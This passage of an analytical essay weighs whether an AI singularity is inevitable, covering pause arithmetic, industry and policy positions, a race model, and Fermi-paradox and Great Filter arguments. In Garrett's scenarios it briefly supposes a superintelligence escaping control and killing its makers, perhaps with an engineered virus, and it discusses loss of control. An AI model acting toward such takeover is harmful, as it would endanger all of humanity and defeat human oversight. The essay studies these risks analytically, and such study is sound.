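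The comparison is not quite right, because any one of Fermi's cadmium strips kept his pile below the threshold, while a waiting period lengthens each pass through the loop without changing the strength of the feedback. A waiting period rules out a finite-time singularity by setting a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, but it might still permit enormous growth. If every new model doubled AI capability and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings in a year, a 67-million-fold increase, while a 90-day wait would allow four, a 16-fold increase. Real training takes months, so the shorter wait may make little difference until AI has sped up everything else.

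On the same day, OpenAI proposed something closer to a limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The limit would be the kind of restraint RAND wants for mirror life if it were permanent and everybody obeyed it, but OpenAI expects to raise it as safety methods improve. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

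The US president, Donald Trump, refused to slow AI development. A few days after saying the country would not be "putting on brakes", he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported on 29 September. The same day, he and several technology companies signed an accord on safety controls, but it is voluntary. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with the calls for a slowdown, which would reduce his company's orders.

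Without the government, the companies may not be free to agree to slow down, because a pact between competitors could count as collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a pact would be legal. As of early December 2026, no law obliged the leading American companies to slow down together. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing, so the refusal may not last either.

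### The competition argument and Borretti's reply

Vinge thought that banning automation only ensures that somebody else gets it first. A simple calculation shows how strongly this argument applies to a pause by a single company. Suppose the leader is $L$ months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for $D$ months, while the rival carries on as before. The pause then delays the first crossing of the threshold by $D$ or $L$ months, whichever is smaller. With a four-month lead, a six-week pause delays the crossing by six weeks, and a ten-year pause delays it by four months.

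However, the rival may change its behavior in response. Amodei believes that when one company adopts a responsible practice, others copy it to attract staff and customers, which he calls a race to the top. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company competing both to be responsible and to stay ahead draws its rivals into both races.

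*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) is the most direct attack on the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. Borretti first objects to the word "inevitable". He argues that almost anything will happen over an unlimited future, including human extinction, and so people go from "it will happen eventually" to "we may as well do it now". He compares this to reasoning that you might as well die today because you will die some day. He suggests attaching a number of years to any claim of inevitability to make it testable.

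Borretti then argues that superintelligence is not inevitable within ten years, because so few people can build it. By his count there are two frontier companies, both in the same city, and they need hundreds of billions of dollars to advance a little. His count leaves out Google, which had a well-received new model in November. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons once looked far more certain, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them. None of the three has them today, but they held back after other countries had already built the bomb, and for a singularity the first crossing is the one that matters.

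Concentration makes restraint easier, but it may not last. If, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls by two-thirds each year, then training that costs 10 billion dollars today would cost about 14 million in six years. A ban would then have to cover more and more laboratories. It would also slow the research that makes training cheaper, although researchers outside its reach could continue.

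The economic argument for inevitability is that nobody will pass up so much money. Borretti replies that rich societies do this all the time. They have regulated nuclear power almost out of existence and made it hard to build a house. He also thinks people would not get the money, because they would lose control of the machines that earned it.

His reply to the argument about China is similar. If Westerners can understand that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and neither side gains by destroying itself. Whether this works depends on how likely each side thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it costs 10, and a loss of control costs everyone 100. Let $q$ be the chance that superintelligence escapes control, whoever builds it. If the rival holds back, building gives an expected value of

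$$10(1 - q) - 100q = 10 - 110q$$

and holding back gives zero. Building is therefore better if $q$ is below about 9%, and holding back is better if it is above. But if the rival is going to build anyway, building first is better at any $q$ below 100%, because the chance of disaster is the same and winning beats losing.

Two governments would thus have good reason to hold back together if both put the risk at 30%, but only if each could check on the other, and they would race if both put it at 2%. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Borretti thinks superintelligence would ruin humanity. Much of their disagreement about whether restraint is feasible follows from this difference. The scientists who warned about mirror life had an easier task, since they largely agreed about the danger and had little to gain by going first.

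Even a successful agreement to hold back a technology would have to keep working. In *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, the historian Thomas Moynihan (2026) borrows the term "absorbing state" from physics for a condition that a system can enter but never leave, such as extinction. A singularity would probably be an absorbing state, but holding back is not, because people who have refused to build a machine for a century can still build it the next year.

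This asymmetry seems to favour Bostrom. If the chance of a crossing stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is about 0.004%. But if it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, as treaties and routine inspections take hold, the chance of never crossing is about 82%. Restraint can therefore last for ever even with some risk every year, provided it strengthens faster than the technology becomes easier to build.

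## Hanson's Great Filter and what the silent sky can show

All the cases so far come from one planet. If a singularity is possible, other civilisations may already have had one, and astronomers might be able to see the results. In 1950, Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation around any of them.

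Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned Fermi's question into an argument about probabilities. He listed nine steps, without claiming that the list was complete:

1. A suitable star system
2. Molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. A civilisation like ours
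9. A "colonization explosion", in which life spreads from star to star and then between galaxies

Life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and Hanson expects any of our descendants who can travel between stars to do the same. Most might stay at home, but a few colonists would be enough. They would also change the places they settled, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Yet astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see with lifeless physical processes. The observable universe has roughly $10^{22}$ stars, and apparently none has led to the ninth step early enough for us to see it. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, or several must be improbable together. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter.

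Biologists have plausible accounts of how life passed each early step, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how people will take the last one. Hanson points out that these accounts cannot all be right. If the improbable step is one we have already passed, such as the origin of life, we have been lucky. If it lies between our present level and expansion, nearly every civilisation like ours fails to expand, and we should expect to fail too. Evidence of life elsewhere would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

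A mailing list member suggested that the filter might be the singularity itself. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Great Filter* that a filter ahead of us would leave us about one chance in $10^{20}$ of starting a wave of colonisation, a prospect he called terrifying. He guessed that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, which he thought people understood least.

He doubted explanations in which civilisations destroy themselves or lose interest in expanding, because these outcomes would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If only one civilisation in a million survived the dangers we face now, that would account for six of the filter's 22 factors of ten, leaving 16 unexplained.

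Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, applied the same test to particular disasters. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are poor candidates for a future filter because some civilisations would escape them by luck, and a single expanding civilisation could fill the galaxy. Self-copying spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. A collapse that delays a civilisation by a thousand years would make no difference either, since some planets are billions of years older than Earth. Bostrom thought the most likely future filter was some technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys it.

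### A model of the silence

The filter argument is about expansion, and a singularity need not lead to expansion. An intelligence explosion might happen on a planet that never sends anything to the stars, and a civilisation might settle the galaxy slowly without one. Applying the argument to singularities takes three quantities:

- $N$ is the expected number of other civilisations that reached our level at a place and time where we could have seen what became of them.
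- $c$ is the chance that such a civilisation crosses the threshold.
- $v$ is the chance that a crossing is visible to us.

The expected number of visible crossings is $Ncv$. If each civilisation's fate is independent of the others', the chance that we see none is

$$P(\text{silence}) = e^{-Ncv}$$

Because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, silence has at least a 5% chance only if $Ncv$ is no more than about 3.

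| $N$ | Largest $cv$ that gives silence a 5% chance | Chance of silence if half of them cross visibly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 1 in $10^{217,147}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 1 in $10^{217}$ |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 1 | no limit | 61% |
| 0.01 | no limit | 99.5% |

A silent sky limits only the product of $N$ (the expected number of civilisations), $c$ (the chance that a civilisation crosses the threshold) and $v$ (the chance that a crossing is visible to us). If $N$ is a million, $cv$ has to be below about 3 in a million, but this could be because almost no civilisations cross or because almost no crossings are visible. If $N$ is 0.01, silence is nearly certain whatever $c$ is, so it is almost no evidence about singularities.

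Ordinary contingency can explain why one civilisation did not cross, but the table also shows that it cannot explain a silent sky in a universe with many civilisations. Suppose that each civilisation has a one-half chance of crossing, depending on its wars, treaties and accidents. Out of a million civilisations, about 500,000 would cross, and if their crossings were visible, we would see them all over the sky.

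The silent sky bears on whether a singularity is impossible or people prevent it. The two people described earlier each gave a singularity a 20% chance, one because it was probably impossible and the other because governments would probably prevent it. If there were a million civilisations whose crossings would all be visible, the first view would give silence an 80% chance. On the second view, each civilisation has an 80% chance of preventing its singularity, so the chance that all million do is $0.8^{1,000,000}$, or about 1 in $10^{96,910}$. So if the universe were crowded and crossings were easy to see, the silence would be strong evidence that a singularity is impossible, or that something stops it almost without exception. It would count against a singularity being historically contingent.

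The silent sky is direct evidence only about whether civilisations have crossed the threshold. The condition for an intelligence explosion could be the same everywhere, and any civilisation with good enough computers could meet it, even if no other civilisation had ever existed. How much we can learn about $c$ therefore depends mostly on $N$.

### How uncertain the number of civilisations is

Astronomers usually estimate the number of currently detectable civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and by the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

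Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence seems puzzling mainly because people put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. In their imaginary example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at any one star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it being empty would be about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But if all nine factors vary over their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors will sometimes be small together.

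They then did the same with the Drake equation, first recombining the estimates in earlier papers and then using ranges they judged reasonable themselves.

| Source of the ranges | Mean number of civilisations | Median | Chance that the expected number is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Their own judgement | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

On the paper's own ranges, the expected number of civilizations is more likely than not to be below 1, although a few very optimistic combinations of values pull the mean into the millions. The same ranges give a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

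Most of this uncertainty is about the origin of life. Nobody knows how often lifeless chemistry produces something that can evolve, and the waiting time might grow exponentially with the size of the molecules required. Sandberg and colleagues therefore gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That figure is a judgement, and a chemist who thought the rate was better known would get a different answer. But they chose a generous median of one origin of life per habitable planet. When they set all the other factors to the most optimistic values in the literature, there was still a 41% chance that the expected number was below 1.

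Their number is closer to the product $Ncv$ for a single galaxy than to the $N$ of the model above, because it already includes the chance that a civilisation is detectable and how long it stays detectable. Most of the uncertainty is about the origin of life, which is part of $N$.

Sandberg and colleagues also calculated that the silence should raise the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on the evidence considered. Failing to find signals from nearby stars hardly raises it, because few searches could have detected a civilisation like ours at any distance. The absence of settlers raises it much more, because a civilisation that spread could have filled the galaxy long ago.

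They conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence about our own future. The reason is that evidence against a product counts most heavily against whichever factor was most uncertain. A small example shows how this works. Suppose that $N$ is either a million or 0.01, that $cv$ is either one half or one in ten million, and that all four combinations are equally likely at first. Each combination gives silence a different chance:

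| | $cv$ = one half | $cv$ = one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ = 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 90% |
| $N$ = 0.01 | 99.5% | practically 100% |

Silence eliminates one combination and hardly affects the other three. It lowers the probability that half of all civilisations cross visibly from 50% to 34%. That probability would fall almost to zero if we knew there had been a million civilisations, and would stay at about 50% if we knew that $N$ was 0.01.

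In this example, silence lowers the estimate of $cv$ appreciably because I let $cv$ vary by a factor of five million. Sandberg and colleagues allowed the fraction of civilisations that become detectable to vary only from 1% to 100%. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if that fraction were radically uncertain, or if people narrowed the uncertainty about our past to less than seven orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks a singularity may be practically impossible, and that only a singularity would make a civilisation visible, should allow for much lower fractions, which makes the silence stronger evidence about the future than it was for Sandberg and colleagues.

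### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Every observer lives on a planet where observers arose, so we could not have found ourselves anywhere else. As Bostrom explains, this observation selection effect means that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth, the one planet we have studied closely, does not make a tiny $N$ unlikely. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners will find that all of them won, whether the odds were one in a hundred or one in ten million.

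Suppose civilisations arise on either one suitable planet in a thousand or one in a million billion. If there are $10^{22}$ suitable planets, even the lower rate gives ten million civilisations. On both hypotheses, some observers find that a civilisation arose on their own planet. Our existence therefore does not help us choose between the two rates, although they differ by a factor of a trillion. This reasoning requires enough planets for at least one civilisation to be likely on either hypothesis.

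The selection effect also weakens a popular argument based on how early life began on Earth. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, their account of a symposium discussion, note that oceans formed more than 4 billion years ago and that life began by 3.8 billion years ago. They suggest that because life started so quickly, the filter might be unlikely to lie at its origin.

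But they also describe the "Gaian bottleneck" hypothesis, under which a quick start would be misleading. It holds that a young planet soon becomes too hot or too cold unless life takes hold early and helps to regulate the climate. Planets where life started late would then have lost their chance, and every surviving civilisation would find that life on its own planet had begun early, even if early starts were extremely rare.

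### Hard steps

The timing of evolution might still contain some information. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Some of the steps to intelligence are hard, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as "being against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time $T$ and that life has to pass $n$ hard steps in order. If step $i$ has a small chance $f_i$ per unit of time, the chance of completing them all is approximately

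$$P \approx f_1f_2\cdots f_n\,\frac{T^n}{n!}$$

When life does succeed, every way of dividing the available time among the steps is about equally likely. The average time for each hard step is therefore $T/(n+1)$, however hard it was.

Hanson illustrates this result with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Each lock has one more dial than the one before, so it takes ten times as long to open.

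| Dials on the lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time if all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The burglar nearly always fails. When he does succeed, the last lock takes no longer than the fourth, although it is ten times harder, so someone who watched only the successes could not tell which of the two was harder. For the same reason, how quickly life began on Earth is poor evidence of how easy that step was.

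The same mathematics has described cancer since 1953. A cell must collect several rare mutations within the body's lifetime to become cancerous, and data on when cancers appear confirm that risk rises as a power of time. The model is harder to check for evolution because there is only one Earth. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from two intervals, using a habitable period of 5.4 billion years. Earth will stay suitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which implies 3.9 hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to begin, which implies 12.5. They settle on six as a cautious middle value. A threefold difference between the estimates is unsurprising because a single interval in this model varies by almost as much as its average length.

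In 1998, Hanson counted about nine hard biological steps and added two others, finding a suitable star system and avoiding self-destruction. If each had a 1% chance, the combined chance would be $0.01^{11}$, or $10^{-22}$, which would leave about one expanding civilisation among all the visible stars. A 1% chance corresponds to a step that takes 30 billion years on average but took only 0.3 billion on Earth. Wilman and colleagues write that the filter then "would be time". Life could keep advancing, but the steps would nearly always take longer than the universe has existed.

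However, multiplying the percentages overstates the filter's strength, because it counts only histories in which every step takes 0.3 billion years or less. One step can take longer if others are quicker. For nine steps that average 30 billion years each and a planet that lasts 5 billion, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, whereas multiplying gives $10^{-18}$. With the two other steps included, some 300,000 stars would have produced expanding civilisations. The nine steps would have to average about 120 billion years each to reduce that to one. The explanation could still be right, but only if evolution was luckier than Hanson's figures suggest.

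### Our early date

Hanson and colleagues argue that if the hard-steps model is right, people have appeared surprisingly early. A planet's chance of producing a civilisation rises as $T^n$, where $T$ is how long it stays habitable and $n$ is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

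One possible reply is that planets around small stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because of flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life elsewhere must follow a path like Earth's. Their own explanation is that civilisations have a deadline for arising. They divide civilisations into quiet ones and "loud" ones, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Once loud civilisations have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any that sees an empty sky must have arisen early.

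On their estimates, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because of a second selection effect. Suppose one starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years and its frontier after two billion, so we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have only about ten million years. After it arrived, nobody like us would be here to see it. So $v$ could be low for observers in our position even if every crossing transformed whole galaxies.

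The argument also applies to quiet civilisations. Suppose that loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, which last a million years on average. The chance of a quiet civilisation becoming loud would have to be below about 1 in 10,000 for even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, and below about 1 in 10 million for one to be active there now. If one in a hundred became loud, ours would probably be the first civilisation in our galaxy. This is the same trade-off as in $Ncv$, with becoming loud as the crossing.

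These conclusions are compatible with those of Sandberg and colleagues about our galaxy, but not about the universe as a whole. Sandberg and colleagues think it quite likely that we are alone in the observable universe, whereas Hanson and colleagues infer that other civilisations already control roughly half of it. That inference depends on several assumptions that nobody can check, including that humanity has some chance of becoming loud and that our date is typical of the dates when loud civilisations begin. It also depends on the hard-steps model, because without it our date needs much less explanation.

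### A history without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. In their alternative, the early Earth was unsuitable for humans and for some of the forms of life that had to come before them. Each stage had to wait for the environment to change, and could then follow without great luck. The timing of human origins would depend on when these environmental changes happened.

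Oxygen shows how this might work. Most complex cells need it, and it began to accumulate in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. The earliest known fossils of complex cells are about 1.8 billion years old. Someone who ignored oxygen could mistake the long wait before it accumulated for evidence of an improbable biological step. Hanson had already noticed this problem in 1998, and accepted that there was probably no hard step when such fossils first appear. He thought hard steps might have occurred earlier, in populations too small to leave fossils.

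Advocates of hard steps also point out that complex cells seem to have evolved only once. Mills and colleagues argue that a step need not be improbable to happen only once. For example, the first organisms to fill a niche might prevent any later ones from getting started.

If they are right, beings like us may be a likely result of a planet and its life developing together. $N$ could then be much larger than the hard-steps model implies, and the silence would put a tighter limit on $cv$. But $N$ could still be small, because few planets might go through the right series of changes, and the origin of life might be rare. Wilman and colleagues also raise the possibility that evolution has many routes and most of them lead away from technology. Complex life could then be common without producing many civilisations.

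### What a search could add

Astronomers may be able to measure part of $N$. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, consider a proposed space telescope that could examine about 60 rocky planets for gases produced by life. If 5% of such planets had detectable life, the chance of finding none among 60 would be $0.95^{60}$, or just under 5%. Finding none would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 5% of such planets have detectable life.

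The same survey would reveal much less about technology. If only three of the 60 planets (5%) were inhabited and none showed signs of technology, the result would be compatible with up to 64% of inhabited planets having it. If all 60 were inhabited and none showed signs of technology, that limit would fall to 5%. But that result would also suggest that life begins easily, which would make an obstacle later in the chain more likely.

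Finding life would change the estimate of $N$ much more than finding none would. If none were found, the 5% limit would still permit billions of inhabited planets in our galaxy, or none besides Earth. Life on even a few of the 60 planets would rule out the extremely low rates that give Sandberg and colleagues their high chance of an empty universe. Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile because, if life began independently on two planets in one solar system, it has probably begun millions of times in the galaxy, and the filter is less likely to be behind us. Life that had spread from one planet to the other would be much weaker evidence that life begins often.

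Some critics at the symposium objected that there is no silence to explain yet, because the search has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues reply that a colonisation explosion would have been obvious by now. Both points seem right, because they concern different kinds of civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues report that a survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. But typical radio leakage from a civilisation like ours would be detectable only within about 60 light years. Astronomers therefore have reasonable evidence against civilisations that take over whole galaxies, but almost none against a singularity whose effects stay on one planet.

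## Civilisations that collapse, stop short or go unseen

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is evidence about singularities only if many civilisations have come close to one. Several proposed explanations assume that many have, and that they then died out, chose to stop growing, reached the limits of technology, or continued where astronomers cannot see them. Each explanation has to hold for almost every civilisation, because a single visible exception would undermine it.

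### Two centuries of radio

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues that, because of AI, nearly every technical civilisation ends within 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable by radio. He assumes that such civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way, and that all of them develop AI early and superintelligence soon afterwards. Software can improve with almost no physical constraints, while settling another planet takes energy, new materials and ways of keeping people alive. Superintelligence therefore arrives while everyone still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can kill them all.

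Garrett describes two such disasters. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons before it is superintelligent, and a conflict might then grow into a nuclear war faster than anyone intended, destroying the civilisation before it crosses the threshold. Or the civilisation might cross the threshold and die as a result, if a superintelligence that no longer needed its makers regarded them as a nuisance and killed them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

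He then uses the Drake equation to estimate $N$, here the number of civilisations transmitting in the Galaxy at any one time. He takes suitable planets to form at about 0.1 a year, and optimistically gives each a one in ten chance of producing a radio civilisation. If a civilisation transmits for $L$ years,

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01L$$

A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations. But Garrett notes that biologists often prefer a chance many orders of magnitude below one in ten. If the chance were one in a million, civilisations could last a million years and $N$ would still be only 0.1, so a quiet Galaxy is possible even with long-lived civilisations.

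The $L$ in the equation is also an average, so a few exceptions can raise it a great deal. If most civilisations transmit for 150 years and a small share for a million, the average can be far above 150 years.

| Share that last a million years | Average lifetime (years) | Number transmitting now | Long-lived share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 1.5 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 | 2.5 | 40% |
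| 1 in 1,000 | 1,150 | 11.5 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,150 | 101 | 99% |

The last column illustrates a finding by Kipping and colleagues that any species we contact will probably have had technology for far longer than humans have, even if most technological species don't last long. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of a year's work in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), reports the finding.

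Radio searches can't yet distinguish between these rows. Garrett points out that large telescopes observe only a small patch of sky at a time and would probably miss a handful of civilisations. The lack of signals is therefore compatible with the lifetimes he proposes for civilisations, but is only weak evidence for them.

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, had already arrived at AI as a candidate for the filter by a process of elimination. He cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of making humans extinct in any given year. At that rate a species would last more than 14,000 years on average, so natural disasters could not explain Garrett's two centuries. Bailey thinks climate change is slow enough for a civilisation to respond to, and that governments understand nuclear weapons well enough to be afraid of using them, whereas AI is spreading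 before anyone fully understands it.

Bailey also rejects the idea that the filter lies in our past, because Earth would then be an unusual planet. But Bailey overlooks the selection effect Bostrom described, which is that every observer lives on such a planet.

### The machines left behind

In Garrett's second disaster, the AI survives. In *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a blog post only a few sentences long, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI could "easily" colonise the universe, so the filter that keeps the sky empty must stop civilisations before they can build one. If AI is easy to build, people might already have built it. Armstrong therefore concluded that the filter must lie behind us unless AI is hard.

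This objection is serious on Garrett's own figures. At one new civilisation a century, ten million would have arisen in the last billion years, and a single expanding successor could have filled the Galaxy in a small part of that time. If each civilisation had more than about a 3 in 10 million chance of leaving behind a machine that expanded visibly, the chance of an empty Galaxy would be below 5%. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space travel, and takes the absence of Galaxy-wide civilisations as further support for a filter. That absence does support a filter, but it counts against one in which a superintelligence kills its makers and lives on.

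His first disaster avoids the difficulty, because a nuclear war would destroy the machines too. On this version, the silence is evidence that civilisations fail just short of a singularity, and we can't infer from it what happens after one. A reader of Armstrong's post raised the same possibility, and another replied that different civilisations would develop technologies in different orders. The fatal technology would have to come just before superintelligence every time. AI weapons fit this better than most candidates because they come from the same research. Even so, a civilisation that had a single government, or was lucky, might survive.

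Other readers suggested that the surviving AI might stay on its home planet. People who build an AI carefully, or as a weapon, would probably give it goals that concern only their own planet. The usual answer is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, which a machine could get from other stars. But if the goal is local and the machine thinks fast, energy that takes centuries to arrive may be useless to it. I find this the best of the replies, though it has to hold for millions of accidents with different causes. One reader proposed an AI that destroys life to end suffering, but another pointed out that it would then have to look for life elsewhere.

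The remaining possibility is that colonisation is harder than Armstrong supposed. He and Anders Sandberg had calculated that six hours of the Sun's energy output could send probes to every reachable galaxy. A sceptical reader answered that this equals about 15 billion years of human energy use at the current rate, and that nobody has seen engineering on that scale anywhere.

The same reader recommended a model by Geoffrey Landis, in which colonists can travel only a limited distance and each colony has only some chance of founding others. If that chance is too low, the expansion dies out, much as a chain reaction does in a small pile of uranium. A single civilisation that could reliably keep its colonies interested in expansion would break the pattern. But perhaps no civilisation wants to expand. One reader observed that modern states could build far bigger tombs than the pyramids, yet no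 ruler in the last century had one built.

### Cities and the shrinking interval

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) starts from a finding about cities. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues showed that many of a city's outputs, including income, patents, disease and crime, grow in proportion to $N^{\beta}$, where $N$ here is the city's population and $\beta$ is about 1.2. A city with twice the people has about 2.3 times as much of each, or about 15% more per head, apparently because people in bigger cities have more contacts. Infrastructure such as roads and cables grows more slowly than population.

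If people use what they produce to support a larger population, the city grows according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}N$$

where $Y_0N^{\beta}$ is the flow of resources, $R$ is what it takes to maintain one person and $E$ is what it takes to add one. Unlike von Foerster's hyperbola, this equation has a critical population, at which the two terms on the right are equal. Below it the city shrinks. Above it, with $\beta$ greater than 1, the city heads for a finite-time singularity.

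No city can supply an infinite population. Bettencourt and colleagues proposed that major innovations change the constants in time and put the city on a new curve, with a singularity at a later date. But the city is now larger, so the next deadline is closer. The interval is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_i^{\,\beta-1}}$$

where $N_i$ is the population at the start of cycle $i$.

Wong and Bartlett conjecture that the internet is turning a civilisation into one global city, with $\beta$ above 1. Deadlines for innovation would then come faster and faster for the whole planet. Eventually a civilisation would need its next innovation sooner than it could produce one, and missing a single deadline might cause its collapse. They call this asymptotic burnout. They suspect that AI might increase $\beta$, since machines can exchange information without the limits of human attention.

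If $\beta$ is between 1 and 2, they say, a civilisation could in theory keep meeting its deadlines for ever, but above 2 the intervals add up to a finite time, so there is a hard cutoff. The threshold of 2 assumes that the starting population rises by the same *amount* each cycle. If it rises by the same *proportion*, the total time is finite for any $\beta$ above 1. The table shows the interval in years, starting from 50.

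| Cycle | Equal amounts, $\beta$ = 1.2 | Equal amounts, $\beta$ = 2.5 | Population doubles, $\beta$ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 | 18 | 44 |
| 5 | 36 | 4.5 | 29 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.6 | 14 |
| All cycles together | infinite | 131 | 386 |

When $\beta$ is 1.2, the interval shortens slowly as the population grows. If nothing else changed, shortening it from 50 years to 5 would take a population 100,000 times as large, which no planet like ours could feed. Such a population is easier to imagine if it includes artificial agents. Wong and Bartlett reply in effect that a war, a disease or a wave of misinformation could make a civilisation miss a deadline much earlier.

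Another problem with the growth equation is that it describes individual cities. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern at one level need not hold at another. Comparisons between countries once suggested that eating fat causes breast cancer, but studies of individuals found no such relationship. The equation's pattern does not hold for all cities either. In Indian cities, crime grows more slowly than population, with an average $\beta$ of 0.87.

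They also dispute the examples of collapse. Wong and Bartlett mention Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, but in each case neighbours or successors took over much of what the fallen city had built up. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half became stronger. Human civilisation as a whole has never collapsed, so there is no example of the event the theory depends on.

### Burnout or a turn from growth

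Wong and Bartlett think that a civilisation can escape burnout by recognising where it is heading and deliberately giving up unlimited growth in favour of stability. They call this a homeostatic awakening. The civilisation must understand the danger early enough to work out how to change course before burnout. They count Bettencourt's 2007 paper as part of humanity's awakening, which would mean that we have understood the danger but have not worked out how to change course.

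Wong and Bartlett say that the number of civilisations that burn out or awaken makes no difference to the silence, because those that burn out can't fill the Galaxy and those that awaken don't want to. On their account, no civilisation crosses the threshold in the growth equation, because growth stops first. They call the barrier inevitable, but it is inevitable only if $\beta$ stays above 1.

This can explain the silence only if almost no civilisation finds a third way, in which growth continues. Jackson and Criado-Perez claim that the chance of continued growth isn't negligible, though they don't claim it is likely. Cities and countries at different stages can learn from each other's crises, and governments may become better at managing growth, perhaps with the help of AI.

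There is little evidence that a whole civilisation could turn away from growth. Wong and Bartlett offer three small precedents: the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. In each case, people gave up a particular thing while their economies kept growing. Bhutan has made happiness a national goal instead of output, but Wong and Bartlett concede it may be a special case.

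World population is a more interesting precedent that fits neither outcome. It followed a curve towards a finite-time singularity until the 1960s, then left it without collapsing. There wasn't much of an awakening either, because people had smaller families for their own reasons. Wong and Bartlett allow that a civilisation might turn away from growth by accident. This makes the turn more plausible, but it also makes the outcome depend on each species' habits, which are a poor basis for a rule with almost no exceptions.

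The turn might not keep a civilisation at home either. A society that valued stability above everything else could still send a few probes to other stars as insurance. Colonies several light years apart could not be parts of one global city, since a reply to any message would take years. Each might burn out, but there would be no reason for them to do so at the same time.

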